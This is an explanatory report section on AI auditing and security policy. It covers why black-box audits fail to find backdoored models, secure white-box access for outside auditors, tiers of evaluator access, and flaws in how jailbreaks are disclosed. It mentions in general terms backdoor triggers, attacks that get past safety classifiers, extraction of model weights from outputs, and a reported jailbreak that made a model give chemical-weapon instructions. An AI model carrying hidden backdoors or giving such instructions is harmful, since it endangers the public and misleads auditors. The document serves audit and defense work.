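Closed access also gives defenders time to prepare. The AI Security Institute calls the period between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and attackers being able to use it an "adaptation buffer". During that time, software companies could, for example, use a restricted model to find and repair flaws in their own products. The buffer lasts only until someone publishes an equally capable model. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If open-weight developers keep up that pace, even perfectly guarded weights would keep a given level of cyber skill from the public for only about half a year.

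### What outside testers lose

Restricted access also limits people trying to find and fix a model's flaws. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss too much.

The first reason they give is that there are too many possible inputs to test. Suppose a model has a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt contains one particular sequence of three tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 33 trillion such sequences. An auditor who tried a million of them at random would have about one chance in 33 million of finding the right one. With white-box access, the auditor could also search with gradients and examine the model's internal values for anything unusual, though this wouldn't guarantee success.

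Black-box access also prevents auditors from testing a system's parts separately. If a filter blocks every harmful request they try, they can't tell whether the model behind it would have refused. If it wouldn't have, the system looks safe only until an attacker gets past the filter or the company offers the same model without it. Auditors who could test the model alone would know how much the system's safety depended on the filter.

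Audit results can also mislead because they depend heavily on which questions the auditors think to ask. A developer that knows the questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues add that auditors with deeper access can fine-tune a model to see which harmful abilities its training has suppressed but not removed. This matters most if someone might later steal the weights or the company might publish them.

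A weak attack makes these problems worse because it may fail even when the model is vulnerable, as happened with the defenses that merely broke the gradient. The UK AI Security Institute's attack on Anthropic's classifiers took about 660,000 queries, and an auditor who stopped after 10,000 would probably have reported that the classifiers withstood the attack. Honest testers also tend to obey rate limits and terms of use, while attackers can open new accounts. An audit report should therefore give the kind of access, the methods and the number of queries along with the success rate. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their access and methods so that readers can interpret the results.

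*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least black-box access, because it shows how the actual system behaves and carries fewer risks than deeper access. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have deeper access in addition to queries, which is compatible with this position.

### Access without a copy

Developers worry that outside testers could leak trade secrets, help competitors copy a model, or tamper with it. Hurel and colleagues add that spies or criminals could steal a tester's login or keep using access that should have expired. Their project, which Google supported, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from AI companies. The worries are reasonable, since LLaMA leaked after Meta shared it with researchers, and a group got into Mythos partly through a contractor's access.

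But testers can do most white-box work without having a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues propose "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any procedure on the model but can't copy its weights. For example, the auditor might submit a program that runs GCG, and the company's machines would compute the gradients and return the results. They say this allows every technique that full white-box access does, including fine-tuning and the study of internal values. They also suggest secure rooms where auditors can work on site, and legal agreements like those in other industries that use auditors.

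An interface that gives auditors gradients also needs limits, because detailed outputs can reveal parts of the model. Carlini and colleagues reconstructed the last layer of two OpenAI models from log probabilities alone, and gradients would reveal much more.

Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels of access for outside evaluators:

| Level | What the evaluator gets |
|---|---|
| 1 | Queries, final outputs and basic documentation |
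| 2 | Some internal information, such as log probabilities, plus fine-tuning and more detailed documentation |
| 3 | Weights, internal values, gradients, training data and full development records |

They warn against treating the first level, where someone can only send queries, as harmless, because that person can still collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models. They recommend matching the security measures to each test. For example, access could expire on a fixed date and cover only the parts of the model needed for the test.

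Practice is moving slowly in this direction. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to internal components and to versions without safeguards where appropriate, but the code doesn't define "sufficient". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers how external reviewers are chosen and what access they get. Even a government tester may see little of a model's internals. The AI Security Institute says it tests through APIs and often can't fine-tune the models. Some of the versions it receives also have different safeguards from the public release, so its results may not apply exactly to what customers use.

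### Reporting a jailbreak

A company can fix a flaw in a hosted model only after learning of it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that outsiders often have no good way to report flaws. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (then named xAI) about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

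OpenAI and Anthropic pay researchers for some jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must first be admitted to the company's program and sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement bars them from disclosing even flaws the company has already fixed, unless it consents. A researcher who finds that one jailbreak works on several companies' models may not be free to warn the other companies. Each company also grades the reports itself, often by criteria it doesn't publish, and has a reason to play down the results.

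Anthropic has shown that a more open arrangement is possible. After a reported cyber jailbreak led the US government to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, the company opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can submit a report without signing a nondisclosure agreement, but Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. Those who report a jailbreak can tell other affected companies, and can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic.

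Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every leading developer to take four steps now:

- limit nondisclosure agreements to dangerous details, and let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period
- publish the criteria for grading a jailbreak's severity
- accept reports all year and for many kinds of harm
- share jailbreaks and fixes with other developers

For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, notify all affected companies and relevant governments, and allow a limited time for repairs before the researcher publishes. It would also pay researchers from a fund supported by the companies, and publish statistics on how long fixes take. They based the idea on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI,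 a tool that sends reports about AI systems to that center.

Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he and his organization could benefit from better reporting channels. Google disagrees with part of the argument, saying that disclosure programs are the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Both sides may be right about different jailbreaks, since a company can quickly block a fixed prompt but not a general search method.

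Delaying publication also helps less with open-weight models, because the developer can use the time to improve only its own service and its next release.
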